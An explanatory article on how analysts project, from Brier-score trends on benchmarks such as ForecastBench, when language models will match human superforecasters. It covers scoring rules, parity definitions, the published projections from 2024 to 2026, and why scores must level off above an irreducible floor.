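# Projecting from Brier-score trends when language models will match human forecasters

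## Brier scores, human baselines and the meaning of a parity date

Forecasters assign probabilities to future events, such as a 70% chance that a central bank will cut rates in June. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also produce these probabilities on request, and successive generations have become better at it. Since 2024 several groups have tried to predict when the models will match the best human forecasters. They plot the accuracy of each new model, draw a line through the points and extend it until it reaches the human score. The date at which it does so is called the parity date.

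### The Brier score

Most of these plots have the Brier score on the vertical axis. Brier (1950) proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* as a way to grade weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores are averaged over all the questions, and a lower average is better.

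| Forecast | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 70% | yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| 20% | no | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| 60% | no | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The mean of the four scores is 0.125. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from the one forecast on the wrong side of 50%. A forecast of 95% on that question would have scored 0.90.

Brier scores range from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and always right, to 1, for one who is always certain and always wrong. Saying 50% every time gives 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher score would have done better to say 50% every time. Some older work uses a doubled scale that runs from 0 to 2. AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed the big forecasting tournaments of the 2010s, quotes 0.14 on the doubled scale for one season's best forecaster, which is roughly 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale.

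Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects to score 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 100%, and no answer beats the honest one. Under a rule that charged the plain distance instead of its square, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, the same person would do best to say 100%. (The 0.21 that remains is the event's own unpredictability, which no skill removes.)

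### ForecastBench

Most of the projections use data from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that the Forecasting Research Institute maintains. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated system that issues new questions every two weeks, collects the forecasts and grades them as events unfold. Earlier tests used questions with known answers, which might have been in a model's training data. ForecastBench avoids this problem by using questions whose outcomes have not happened yet.

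The questions come in two types. A program writes the dataset questions from templates and statistical series, such as whether there will be more riots in the Philippines over the coming months than the recent average, or whether it will be warmer at the Abbeville weather station on a given day. Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight horizons, from a week to ten years. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and cover topics such as the spread of bird flu or a clash between India and Pakistan. Since the update that Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), each round has had 250 questions of each type.

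The overall score is the mean of two averages, one for market questions and one for dataset questions, but far fewer market questions have resolved. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a recalculation from the benchmark's public code and data, counts 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions in the human score. One market question therefore moves the overall human score about nine times as much as one dataset question.

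There are also two leaderboards. The Baseline board ranks unmodified models, without tools or access to the market price. The Tournament board allows any enhancement, including a scaffold, which is software around a model that searches, splits up questions or combines several forecasts. The institute's own test runs on that board include the current market price in the prompt. Claims about models and top humans usually refer to the Tournament board, and according to Dominus, the institute plans to retire the Baseline board. Two scoring changes matter for later comparisons. A difficulty adjustment lets the institute compare forecasters who answered different questions, and since March 2026 the Brier Index has expressed the same score as a percentage, where higher is better.

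### The humans in the comparison

The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran in a 2011–2015 forecasting tournament held by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Each year the project gave the name to the most accurate 2% of its volunteers. AI Impacts reports that about 70% of them kept that status the following year, so luck explains only a small part of their accuracy.

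ForecastBench's human scores date from the summer of 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public through Prolific, a survey platform, and Facebook advertisements. Each spent an hour on 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200, which gave an average of 49 answers per question. The researchers also recruited 39 superforecasters, who had nine days and also began with 20 random questions each. From about halfway through, the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. An average of eight superforecasters answered each question, though some questions had only three. The initial assignments would have given about four answers per question, so roughly half of the superforecasters' forecasts were presumably on questions they chose.

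On every question the researchers took the median answer of each group and scored it as if it came from a single forecaster. These were the results, next to the best language model of the time:

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with current prices and data values in the prompt | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
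| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

When a market question was still open, the researchers graded forecasts against the platform's latest crowd estimate, so the market scores partly measure how closely forecasts agreed with the crowd.

A group's median forecast is harder to match than a typical member's. Suppose three people give 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117, while their median forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The Brier score of a group's mean forecast equals the members' average score minus the variance of their forecasts, so the mean can never do worse than that average. The median can, but a single extreme forecast has little effect on it, and in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) the median of thirty forecasts generally beat the mean.

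How much harder it is to match a crowd than an individual depends on the individual. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, reports that a crowd's average forecast beats that of a randomly chosen member and sometimes beats those of nearly all members. But the crowd rarely beats its best member in a given contest. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) covers more than ten thousand contests among professional economic forecasters, and the median forecast beat every participant in just 2.6% of them. However, those were single contests over point estimates, and a forecaster who wins one by luck is likely to do worse in the next.

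A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 announcement complained that it compares one model with the median of a crowd, when the fair match would be one model against one superforecaster, or a crowd against a crowd. The complaint applies to the Baseline board, but less to the Tournament board, where entrants may pool as many forecasts as they like. Even so, when Karger and colleagues pooled forecasts from three models with three prompts each in 2024, none of the resulting ensembles reached their top ten.

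Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, thinks the human target is too low. Its *Not So Fast* (July 2026) describes the 2024 panel as individuals working largely alone. That understates the discussion stage, but the company has a point about the panel's size and method. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) says that the company's smallest commissions use at least sixteen superforecasters per question, assign people to challenge the consensus, and allow time to update forecasts. In the original tournament, teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. The superforecaster median is therefore hard for a lone forecaster to match, but probably somewhat worse than what superforecasters can achieve when organised this way.

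### How a projection works

The recipe has hardly changed since 2024.

1. Choose a score, and take the human group's result on it as a fixed horizontal line. This assumes that people do not improve, with or without AI help.
2. Select the models. Most analysts keep only the record series, the models that were the most accurate so far when they came out. That leaves very few points: *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, an analysis from mid-2025, had three.
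3. Choose the horizontal axis. With release dates the line leads directly to a calendar date. Karger and colleagues used two other axes, the computation that went into training a model and its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Either of these gives a threshold, and the analyst then needs a second forecast of when models will reach it. *Forecasting AI Forecasting* got from computation to dates by assuming that the largest training runs grow 4.9-fold each year.
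4. Fit a curve, which has nearly always been a straight line.
5. Solve for the point where the curve meets the human score.

A parity date is the date at which the trend in record model scores reaches the human score, and a single good model can get there earlier. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues projected parity for November 2026. They put the superforecaster median at 0.081 after the difficulty adjustment and the best model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101, with the record improving by about 0.016 a year. Measured from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, the gap of 0.020 would close in fifteen months at that rate, giving parity in May 2026. The projected date is later because a fitted line need not pass through the latest record. A line that reaches 0.081 in November 2026 would have stood at about 0.109 in February 2025, so GPT-4.5 was about six months ahead of the trend.

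### Three things "parity" can mean

A projected parity date is when the point estimate of the model's Brier score is expected to equal that of the human score or drop below it. People also speak of parity when the two scores do not differ significantly in a statistical test. Some readers take the word to mean that the model forecasts better than humans, which would require a test to show that its score is significantly better.

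With noisy scores, these three events can be years apart. The 2024 superforecaster median had a 95% interval from 0.076 to 0.116, which implies a standard error of about 0.01. Suppose a model answers different questions from the humans and its own score has no error. A conventional two-sided test will then usually miss any gap smaller than about 0.02. If models improve by 0.016 a year, the test will typically stop detecting a human lead about fifteen months before the scores meet and start detecting a machine lead about fifteen months after. "Statistically indistinguishable" is a correct description throughout those two and a half years. Using fewer questions lengthens this period, and with a small enough sample even a poor forecaster is statistically indistinguishable from a superforecaster.

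Models and humans are much easier to compare when they answer the same questions. In 2024 the interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.099 to 0.146, overlapped with that of the superforecasters. Karger and colleagues could still report a clear human lead (p < 0.001) because they compared the two question by question, which cancelled out differences in difficulty. Newer models have answered newer questions, so they can't be compared with those superforecasters in this way.

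The best-known parity claim so far uses "parity" in its statistical sense. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed one-sided p-values of 0.41 for a system from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* noted that the superforecaster median still ranked first overall that month, with a Brier Index of 69.3. A p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a deficit of about one standard error, which is mild evidence that the model is behind and no evidence that the two are equal. To demonstrate equality, a researcher would have to specify beforehand how small a gap counts as negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin.

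A statistical tie can also be short-lived. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, scores a team of bots against a team of professional forecasters using a peer score, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities each side gave to the actual outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that the bots trailed by 8.9 points in the last quarter of 2024, with an interval from −18.8 to 1 (p = 0.079). That difference was not significant at the usual 5% level, but one quarter later the bots trailed by 17.7 points, a significant difference (p = 0.001). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports another statistical tie, but this time the estimate is close to zero, with the professionals only 0.26 points ahead (p = 0.935).

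A model whose point estimate overtakes the human baseline can also fall behind it again. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Good Judgment observed that by mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had fallen back below it.

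## Parity dates projected from score trends, 2024 to early 2026

The projections published between 2024 and March 2026 all extend straight lines, but their parity dates range from 2025 to 2034. Much of that spread comes from differences in the choice of horizontal axis, the grading of questions that were still open, and the human score used as the target, rather than from how fast the models improved.

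### Ratings and computation

The earliest projections are in the ForecastBench paper. Karger and colleagues plotted the overall Brier scores of both weak models and record holders against Chatbot Arena ratings and training computation. According to *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, they used the prompt that gave each model its best score, which for the strongest models included the market price.

The line for Arena ratings is

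Brier score = 0.506 − 0.000298 × rating

so an extra 100 rating points go with a Brier score about 0.03 lower. R² is 0.47, which means that ratings account for just under half of the variation between models. The paper says the line reaches the superforecasters' 0.096 at a rating of 1406, with a 95% interval from 1346 to 1633.

Solving the equation with the printed coefficients for 0.096 gives a different rating, 1376, and rounding could shift that by only a few points. At 1406, the equation gives 0.087. The other plot has a smaller mismatch of the same kind: its stated correlation of −0.67 implies an R² of 0.45, but the paper prints 0.41. Perhaps the figures and the text come from different runs of the analysis. The 30-point discrepancy matters little because the interval is almost 300 points wide.

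The line for training computation is

Brier score = 0.844 − 0.01213 × ln(operations)

where "operations" is the number of arithmetic steps performed in training. Ten times as much computation goes with a score about 0.028 lower. The line reaches the superforecasters at 6.49 × 10²⁶ operations, but the interval runs from 9.69 × 10²⁵ to 8.65 × 10²⁸, a nearly 900-fold range. The correlation is only just significant (p = 0.046), and a p-value that high for a correlation that strong implies about nine models.

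Models came close to both thresholds within months. *Forecasting AI Forecasting* cites an estimate that training Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If the largest training runs grow 4.9-fold a year, as that post assumed, they would have reached the computation threshold around May 2025 and would reach the top of its interval in June 2028. The top Arena ratings passed 1400 in early 2025. When the thresholds are converted to dates, both trends imply parity in the first half of 2025.

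That projection was too early. The computation line predicts a score of 0.099 for a model of Grok 3's size, only 0.003 behind the superforecasters. GPT-4.5, which came out in the same month as Grok 3, was still the best-scoring model in October 2025, and it trailed the superforecasters by 0.020.

The mix of models may be part of the reason. Karger and colleagues tested 17 models, including small ones such as Mistral 7B, so much of the slope reflects improvement from poor to fair forecasting. Improving from good to expert could be harder. An Arena rating also measures which answers users prefer, so a developer can raise it with better style or formatting without improving the model's forecasts.

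### How open questions moved a date by five years

*Forecasting AI Forecasting*, a LessWrong post, also plotted scores against release dates, using the ForecastBench leaderboard of 8 June 2025. The three record models were apparently GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The post fitted one line to their overall scores and another to their scores on resolved questions alone. The first line reaches superforecaster level in December 2028 and the second in May 2034, although the two graphs look almost the same.

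The overall score included open market questions, and grading these against the crowd's latest estimate favours a forecaster who repeats the crowd. Suppose the crowd says 30%, a model copies it, and a superforecaster says 15%. While the question is open, the model scores 0 and the superforecaster 0.0225. Now suppose the superforecaster is right about the chances. Once the question resolves, the model's expected score is 0.150 and the superforecaster's is 0.1275. The superforecaster now leads by 0.0225, exactly the amount by which the model led before. (If the crowd was right, the model deserved its lead.)

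Karger and colleagues' own results show how large this effect can be. They published scores for the July 2024 forecasts in two versions of their paper, and more questions had resolved by the second. These are the scores on market questions:

| Forecaster | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| Public median | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| GPT-4, with the market price | 0.056 | 0.096 |
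| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the market price | 0.067 | 0.107 |

In the earlier version, the public was slightly ahead of the superforecasters, and GPT-4 trailed the superforecasters by 0.005. In the later version, GPT-4 trailed them by 0.022. The superforecasters' overall lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet also grew, from 0.018 to 0.026, although nobody had made a new forecast. Their lead over Claude rose from 0.016 to 0.033 on market questions and stayed at 0.020 on dataset questions.

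A projected date is very sensitive to changes like this when the slope is shallow, because the waiting time is the gap divided by the slope. The post's two dates are 4.5 and 9.9 years after the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. If, for illustration, the gap was 0.018 in the first case and 0.026 in the second, the slopes would be 0.0040 and 0.0026 a year. Over the fifteen months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score changes implied by those slopes would differ by less than 0.002, under a tenth of the margin of error on either model's score. Differences too small to measure could therefore account for the rest of the five-year shift.

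The resolved-only line measures accuracy more directly, since it compares forecasts with what happened. However, it is based on fewer questions, and a line through three points is not very reliable. The author warned that both projections would "surely be wildly off" and gave a personal median of mid-2026, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2030.

That estimate was much earlier than either line because the author expected rapid gains from better scaffolds, and later from AI systems that do AI research. One reader who builds forecasting bots agreed about scaffolds. Another reader quoted Metaculus's conclusion from its early 2025 tournament that the underlying model matters most and that prompting and other software add only marginal gains. ForecastBench's results in January 2026 partly supported the first reader.

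### A doubtful human target

A third projection comes from *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025), which tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. Each model received summaries of relevant news articles and forecast each question five times. On the main set of 334 questions, the median of the five forecasts scored 0.135 for OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model, and 0.195 for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lu plotted the closed models' scores against their release dates and concluded that models would reach superforecaster level before May 2027 if they kept improving linearly.

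The score used for "superforecaster level" appears not to be comparable with the model scores. Lu compares o3's Brier score of 0.135 with 0.0225 for ten experts whom Metaculus had hired to answer some of the same questions. A table in the paper labels 0.0225 as the experts' median and gives their mean as 0.157, whereas the model scores appear to be means over questions, as Brier scores normally are.

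Median and mean Brier scores can differ widely. A forecaster who puts 90% and 85% on the right answers to two questions, and 70% on the wrong answer to a third, scores 0.01, 0.0225 and 0.49. The median is 0.0225 and the mean is 0.174. A median of 0.0225 means that the experts put about 85% on the right answer to a typical question, but unlike a mean, it doesn't reflect how large their worst misses were.

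The projected date seems to use the experts' median score of 0.0225 as the target. To reach it by May 2027 from o3's 0.135 in April 2025, model scores would have to fall by about 0.054 a year. That is a plausible slope for Lu's trend line, since scores fell by 0.060 in the ten months between the releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3. If the target were the experts' mean of 0.157, o3 and GPT-4.1 would already have passed it in April 2025, before the paper appeared.

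That would not have been good evidence of parity either, because the experts answered only 157 of the 334 questions, and those may have been harder than average. They answered 41 of the 130 questions in the second set, with a mean score of 0.122, slightly better than o3-pro's 0.131 on the full set. Metaculus's own comparison from early 2025 scored professionals and bots on the same questions, and the professionals were clearly ahead. Lu's date is therefore hard to interpret and deserves little weight.

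The slope may also be too steep. All the questions had resolved before o3 was released, and Karger and colleagues warn that the later stages of training can give a model information from after its official cut-off date. If that happened here, the newest models would have gained most. The news articles are a less likely source of leaked answers, because Lu took care over them and the scores barely changed on the second set of questions, for which she collected articles as the questions opened.

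### The institute's first date

By October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had scores for newer models and a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Bastani and colleagues presented their projection as evidence in a disagreement between the election forecaster Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen. Silver had predicted that AI would need 10–15 years to match top human forecasters, while Cowen expected it to take one or two.

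Their data favoured Cowen, since the fitted line reaches the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, better than the line's value of about 0.140 for that date. GPT-4.5 also did better than the line, so other models in the fit must have done worse than the line.

GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters did not forecast any of the same questions. The institute estimates each market question's difficulty from the market's own error. For dataset questions, it fits a statistical model that separates question difficulty from forecaster skill. Comparing GPT-4.5 with the superforecasters therefore depends on a chain of intermediate language models whose questions overlapped.

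The institute also fitted each type of question separately:

| Questions | Best model | Improvement per year | Parity date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | o3 | 0.020 | June 2026 | November 2025 – April 2027 |
| Market | GPT-4.5 | 0.015 | March 2026 | March 2025 – December 2028 |
| Overall | GPT-4.5 | 0.016 | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 |

The overall date can be later than both of the others, even though the overall score is the average of the two, because each line follows its own series of record scores. If all three lines went through the same models, the overall date would have to fall between the other two. Suppose one model scores 0.10 on dataset questions and 0.14 on market questions, and another scores the reverse. The record is 0.10 on each type, but the best overall score is 0.12. The overall date depends on the best single entrant, even if different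 models hold the records on each type. An ensemble that used the better model for each type could reach parity earlier.

The market date is also weak because several models copied the market price from their prompts. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions and were typically within half a percentage point of it on the rest.

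A model that copies market prices can only be as accurate as the market. In August 2026 Dominus calculated that a forecaster who always submitted the displayed price would score 70.93 on the Brier Index for market questions, 4.67 points below the superforecasters. To close that gap, a model has to identify when the price is wrong, and a trend line through models that are learning to copy is little help in predicting when models will be able to do that.

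On the Baseline board, where models do not see the market price, their scores on market questions improved by 0.036 a year, more than twice the Tournament rate. This faster improvement may help explain why Lu's line, which also came from models without prices, was so steep. But these models started much further behind, and they may not keep improving at the same rate once they match the market.

### Two updates and a four-month slip

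The next projection came in January 2026, after the institute had opened the Tournament board to outside teams. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported a tie for second place between a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 and an ensemble from Cassi AI, both 0.017 behind the superforecasters. The paper again projected parity in November 2026, with a narrower interval of January 2026 to November 2027. It also gave separate dates of June 2026 for dataset questions and August 2026 for market questions.

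The gap to the best entrant had narrowed by only 0.003 since October, but the projected parity date had not moved because GPT-4.5 had been ahead of the trend. The October trend line implied a gap of about 0.017 for a record-setting model in October 2025, when xAI ran its preview, and the preview's gap matched that figure.

But the new leaders, unlike GPT-4.5, used scaffolds, meaning software built around the models. xAI let its model search the web and posts on X and run Python code, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi's system wrote sub-questions, searched for recent information, combined forecasts from o3 and GPT-5, and had another model review the reasoning. If the result differed a lot from the market price, a model could revise it. This last step alone improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half the remaining distance to the superforecasters. Scaffolds therefore mattered,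 and a trend line from plain GPT-4 to these entries measures the combined progress of models and scaffolds. The line could keep falling if only one of the two improved, but it could also flatten once teams have made the easiest improvements to their scaffolds.

In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues projected parity on the Brier score for March 2027, four months later than the previously projected date, with an interval from February 2026 to January 2028. They did not explain the change, but the published numbers narrow down the possible causes. A straight-line projection on the Brier Index gives May 2027.

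Grok 4.20 and Cassi's ensemble were still the best entries, and they were still 0.017 behind. The most recent progress did not look slower either. The improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Grok 4.20 was 0.015 in January. In the March post it was 2.4 points on the Brier Index, which converts back to about 0.016.

The fitted line must therefore have changed even though its latest points had not. If it passed through Grok 4.20 both times, its slope flattened from about 0.016 to 0.012 a year. The most likely cause is revised scores for older models. If the revision gave GPT-4 a better score, for example, the line would start lower and fall more gently.

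ForecastBench revises old scores. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, but their published score went from 0.081 in October 2025 to about 0.085 in January 2026 and 0.086 in March. Dominus explains part of the change. On market questions, the Tournament board measures how much better or worse a forecaster did than the market price, then adds the average difficulty of all the market questions so far. As harder questions resolve, the average rises and everyone's score gets worse.

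This kind of drift makes it misleading to compare scores from different months. The best entrant's score worsened slightly, from 0.101 in October to 0.102 in January and 0.103 in March, even though the gap to the superforecasters shrank and then held steady. The drift cannot explain why the parity date slipped, because adding the same amount to every score shifts the trend line and the human target together, and they still meet on the same day. A revision can move the date only if it changes some forecasters' scores more than others'. That can happen as more of a model's own questions resolve, or when the institute re-estimates the difficulty of dataset questions.

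The slip in the projected date was small compared with the interval around either date, and the Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July 2026, before both dates. Still, the slip shows that a projected parity date can move by months without any new model or human forecast.

### The projections side by side

The table's "target" is the human score that the trend line has to reach. The January 2026 target is the best entrant's score minus the published gap, and Lu's target is the score that her date appears to imply.

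| Projection | Models and horizontal axis | Target | Crossing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | Models of all strengths, by Arena rating | 0.096 | 1406 (1376 from the printed coefficients) | 1346 – 1633 |
| Karger and colleagues | About nine models, by training computation | 0.096 | 6.49 × 10²⁶ operations | 9.69 × 10²⁵ – 8.65 × 10²⁸ |
| *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, June 2025, all questions | Three record models, by release date | Superforecaster median | December 2028 | None given |
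| *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, June 2025, resolved questions | Three record models, by release date | Superforecaster median | May 2034 | None given |
| Lu, 2025 | Closed models, by release date | 0.0225 | Before May 2027 | None given |
| Bastani and colleagues, October 2025 | Leading models, by release date | 0.081 | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 |
| Bastani and colleagues, January 2026 | Leading models and outside entries, by date | 0.085 | November 2026 | January 2026 – November 2027 |
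| Kučinskas and colleagues, March 2026, Brier score | Leading models and outside entries, by date | 0.086 | March 2027 | February 2026 – January 2028 |
| Kučinskas and colleagues, March 2026, Brier Index | Leading models and outside entries, by date | 70.6% | May 2027 | April 2026 – May 2028 |

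## Why the Brier score must level off above zero

A Brier score is an average of squares, so it can't fall below 0, but a straight line that slopes downward eventually does. The October 2025 projection puts the record model at 0.081 in November 2026, with scores falling by 0.016 a year. At that rate the line reaches 0 around the end of 2031. To score 0, a model would have to put 0% or 100% on every question and never be wrong, even about riots in the Philippines or the temperature at Abbeville on a given day. The trend has to flatten before then, because part of every forecaster's score comes from the unpredictability of the events.

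### The floor and the avoidable error

Let p be the true chance of an event, meaning the probability that an ideal reasoner would give it with the information available, and let f be the forecast. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − f)². Otherwise the score is f². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f²

Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

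expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The second term is avoidable error, which is zero when the forecast equals the true chance. The first term doesn't contain f, so no forecaster can reduce it. It is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, 0.09 for one with a 10% or 90% chance, and about 0.01 for one with a 1% chance. Its average over a set of questions is the floor, the lowest Brier score a forecaster can expect on them.

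Other strictly proper scores (those that only an honest forecast optimises) have floors too. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, splits the expected value of any such score into the same two parts. Switching to a logarithmic score changes the size of the floor but doesn't remove it.

As an example, suppose that seven in ten questions have a true chance of 2% and three in ten have a true chance of 25%. The floor is

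0.7 × (0.02 × 0.98) + 0.3 × (0.25 × 0.75) = 0.070

A forecaster who scores 0.081 on these questions is only 0.011 above the floor. That corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points, since 0.105² is 0.011.

The floor is an expected value, so a forecaster's actual score can fall above or below it by luck. On 500 questions with this mix, the score of a forecaster who knew every true probability would have a standard error of about 0.007 and would be worse than 0.081 roughly one time in fifteen.

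### Murphy's decomposition

Nobody can observe true chances, so the floor can't be calculated from a list of forecasts and outcomes. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to split the score using only quantities that can be. Group the forecasts by their value. Let fₖ be the forecast in group k, nₖ the number of questions in the group, oₖ the share of them that resolved yes, N the total number of questions and ō the overall share that resolved yes. Then

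Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)². This measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)². This measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Higher is better.
- Uncertainty = ō(1 − ō). This depends only on the outcomes.

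Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a simpler way to read the three terms. Uncertainty is the score from forecasting the overall yes rate, ō, on every question. Reliability is how much a forecaster's score would improve by replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed for it. Resolution is how much better these corrected forecasts would score than the constant one.

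In the example above, 8.9% of the questions resolve yes on average. Four forecasters would expect these results:

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.169 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.250 |
| 8.9% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 5% on the unlikely group, 40% on the other | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| 2% on the unlikely group, 25% on the other | 0 | 0.011 | 0.081 | 0.070 |

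A forecaster can score 0.081 on these questions by knowing only how often the answer is yes. The same score would be impressive on a more balanced set. If half the questions in each group asked about the opposite outcome, so that those questions had chances of 98% and 75%, the floor would still be 0.070 but uncertainty would rise to 0.25. We therefore can't tell from a Brier score how much skill it took or how much room for improvement is left unless we also know something about the questions.

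A forecaster can improve reliability and resolution, but not uncertainty. Reliability is usually easier to improve, because anyone with a record of past forecasts can look for systematic overconfidence and correct it. Improving resolution takes more information or better use of it. The lowest achievable Brier score is uncertainty minus the highest resolution the available information allows.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave older Claude and Qwen models questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no news or prices. On recent questions, a Claude Opus model had a Brier score of 0.193, made up of 0.012 for miscalibration, minus 0.034 for resolution, plus 0.215 for uncertainty. Perfect recalibration would have lowered the score only to 0.181, so most of the possible improvement had to come from resolution. The paper calls the uncertainty term "irreducible",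 but the model scored below 0.215, so that term isn't the floor. Li and colleagues did not measure the best achievable score.

### What moves the floor

More information lowers the floor. *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015) works through an example with eight cases, five of them positive, each described by two features. Converted to the 0-to-1 scale, the floor is 0.234 for someone who knows only that five in eight are positive, 0.219 for someone who also sees the first feature, and 0.188 for someone who sees both. Kull and Flach call this last figure the irreducible loss, but a third feature could lower it again.

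*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) divides the expected score into miscalibration, information that the forecaster had but lost in reducing it to a single number, and a floor that only better data can lower. In one of its examples, half of the cases have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance, and a forecaster gives 50% for all of them. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since half of the events happen, but they score 0.25, of which 0.16 is lost information and 0.09 is the floor.

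Suppose a central bank has voted to cut rates but hasn't announced it. An outsider who rightly gives a cut a 70% chance has a floor of 0.21, while a committee member has a floor of 0. Most research leaves a forecaster somewhere between the two. A model that searches the web has a lower floor than one that relies on its training data, so the scaffolds in recent ForecastBench entries can lower a model's floor as well as bring the model closer to it. Bröcker proves more generally that if one forecaster could imitate another's forecasts by adding random noise to their own, the first has at least as much resolution as the second.

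A plateau in scores also doesn't prove that forecasters have reached the limit of what anyone could predict. In Li and colleagues' test, four Claude models all scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on the recent questions, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. The models may have been close to the best score possible from the question alone, or they may have shared the same weaknesses. Either way, the best possible score would have been lower for a forecaster who had read the news.

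The floor for a given question usually falls as its resolution date approaches. Suppose a question asks whether a price will be higher in 100 days than it is today, and the price moves as a pure random walk. The expected floor is 0.25 at the start, 0.167 halfway through, 0.072 with ten days left and 0.023 with one day left. But a question with a longer horizon can have a lower floor. If an index rises by 6% a year on average, with typical yearly swings of 15 percentage points around that, the chance that it will be higher than today is about 52% after a week and 90% after ten years, so the floor is 0.25 for the one-week question and 0.09 for the ten-year question. Many of ForecastBench's dataset questions compare a future value with the current one over a similar range of horizons, so their floors probably differ widely.

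The floor also depends on the mix of topics. Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on Li and colleagues' weather questions and 0.205 on sports. Some of that difference presumably comes from different floors, but scores by topic also depend on the forecaster and on luck. For example, on 34 geopolitical questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. When a benchmark's questions change, its floor changes too. A difficulty adjustment doesn't prevent this, because it can't make the events more predictable.

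### Before or after the human score

The floor means the Brier score can't keep falling linearly, but the decline could slow either before or after models reach the human score. Superforecasters scored 0.081, so, luck aside, the floor for anyone with their information is no higher than that. The unpredictability of events therefore can't prevent a model with the same information from matching them, though it could prevent a model with less, such as one without access to news.

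Progress may still slow down before parity, because the score squares the errors. A typical error of 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to the score. Halving the error to 10 points reduces that to 0.01, a drop of 0.03, but halving it again to 5 points reduces it to 0.0025, a drop of only 0.0075. A model whose errors shrink by the same proportion every year will therefore seem to slow down as it nears the floor.

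How much this matters for parity depends on how far the floor is below the human score. If the floor was 0.070, as in the example, GPT-4.5's score of 0.101 in October 2025 implies a typical error of 17.6 percentage points. The superforecasters' was 10.5, so a model would have to cut GPT-4.5's error by 40% to match them. If the floor was 0.030, a cut of 15% would be enough. After parity, a model whose score kept falling by 0.016 a year would go from the superforecasters' 0.081 to the higher floor in about eight months, and to the lower one in a little over three years.

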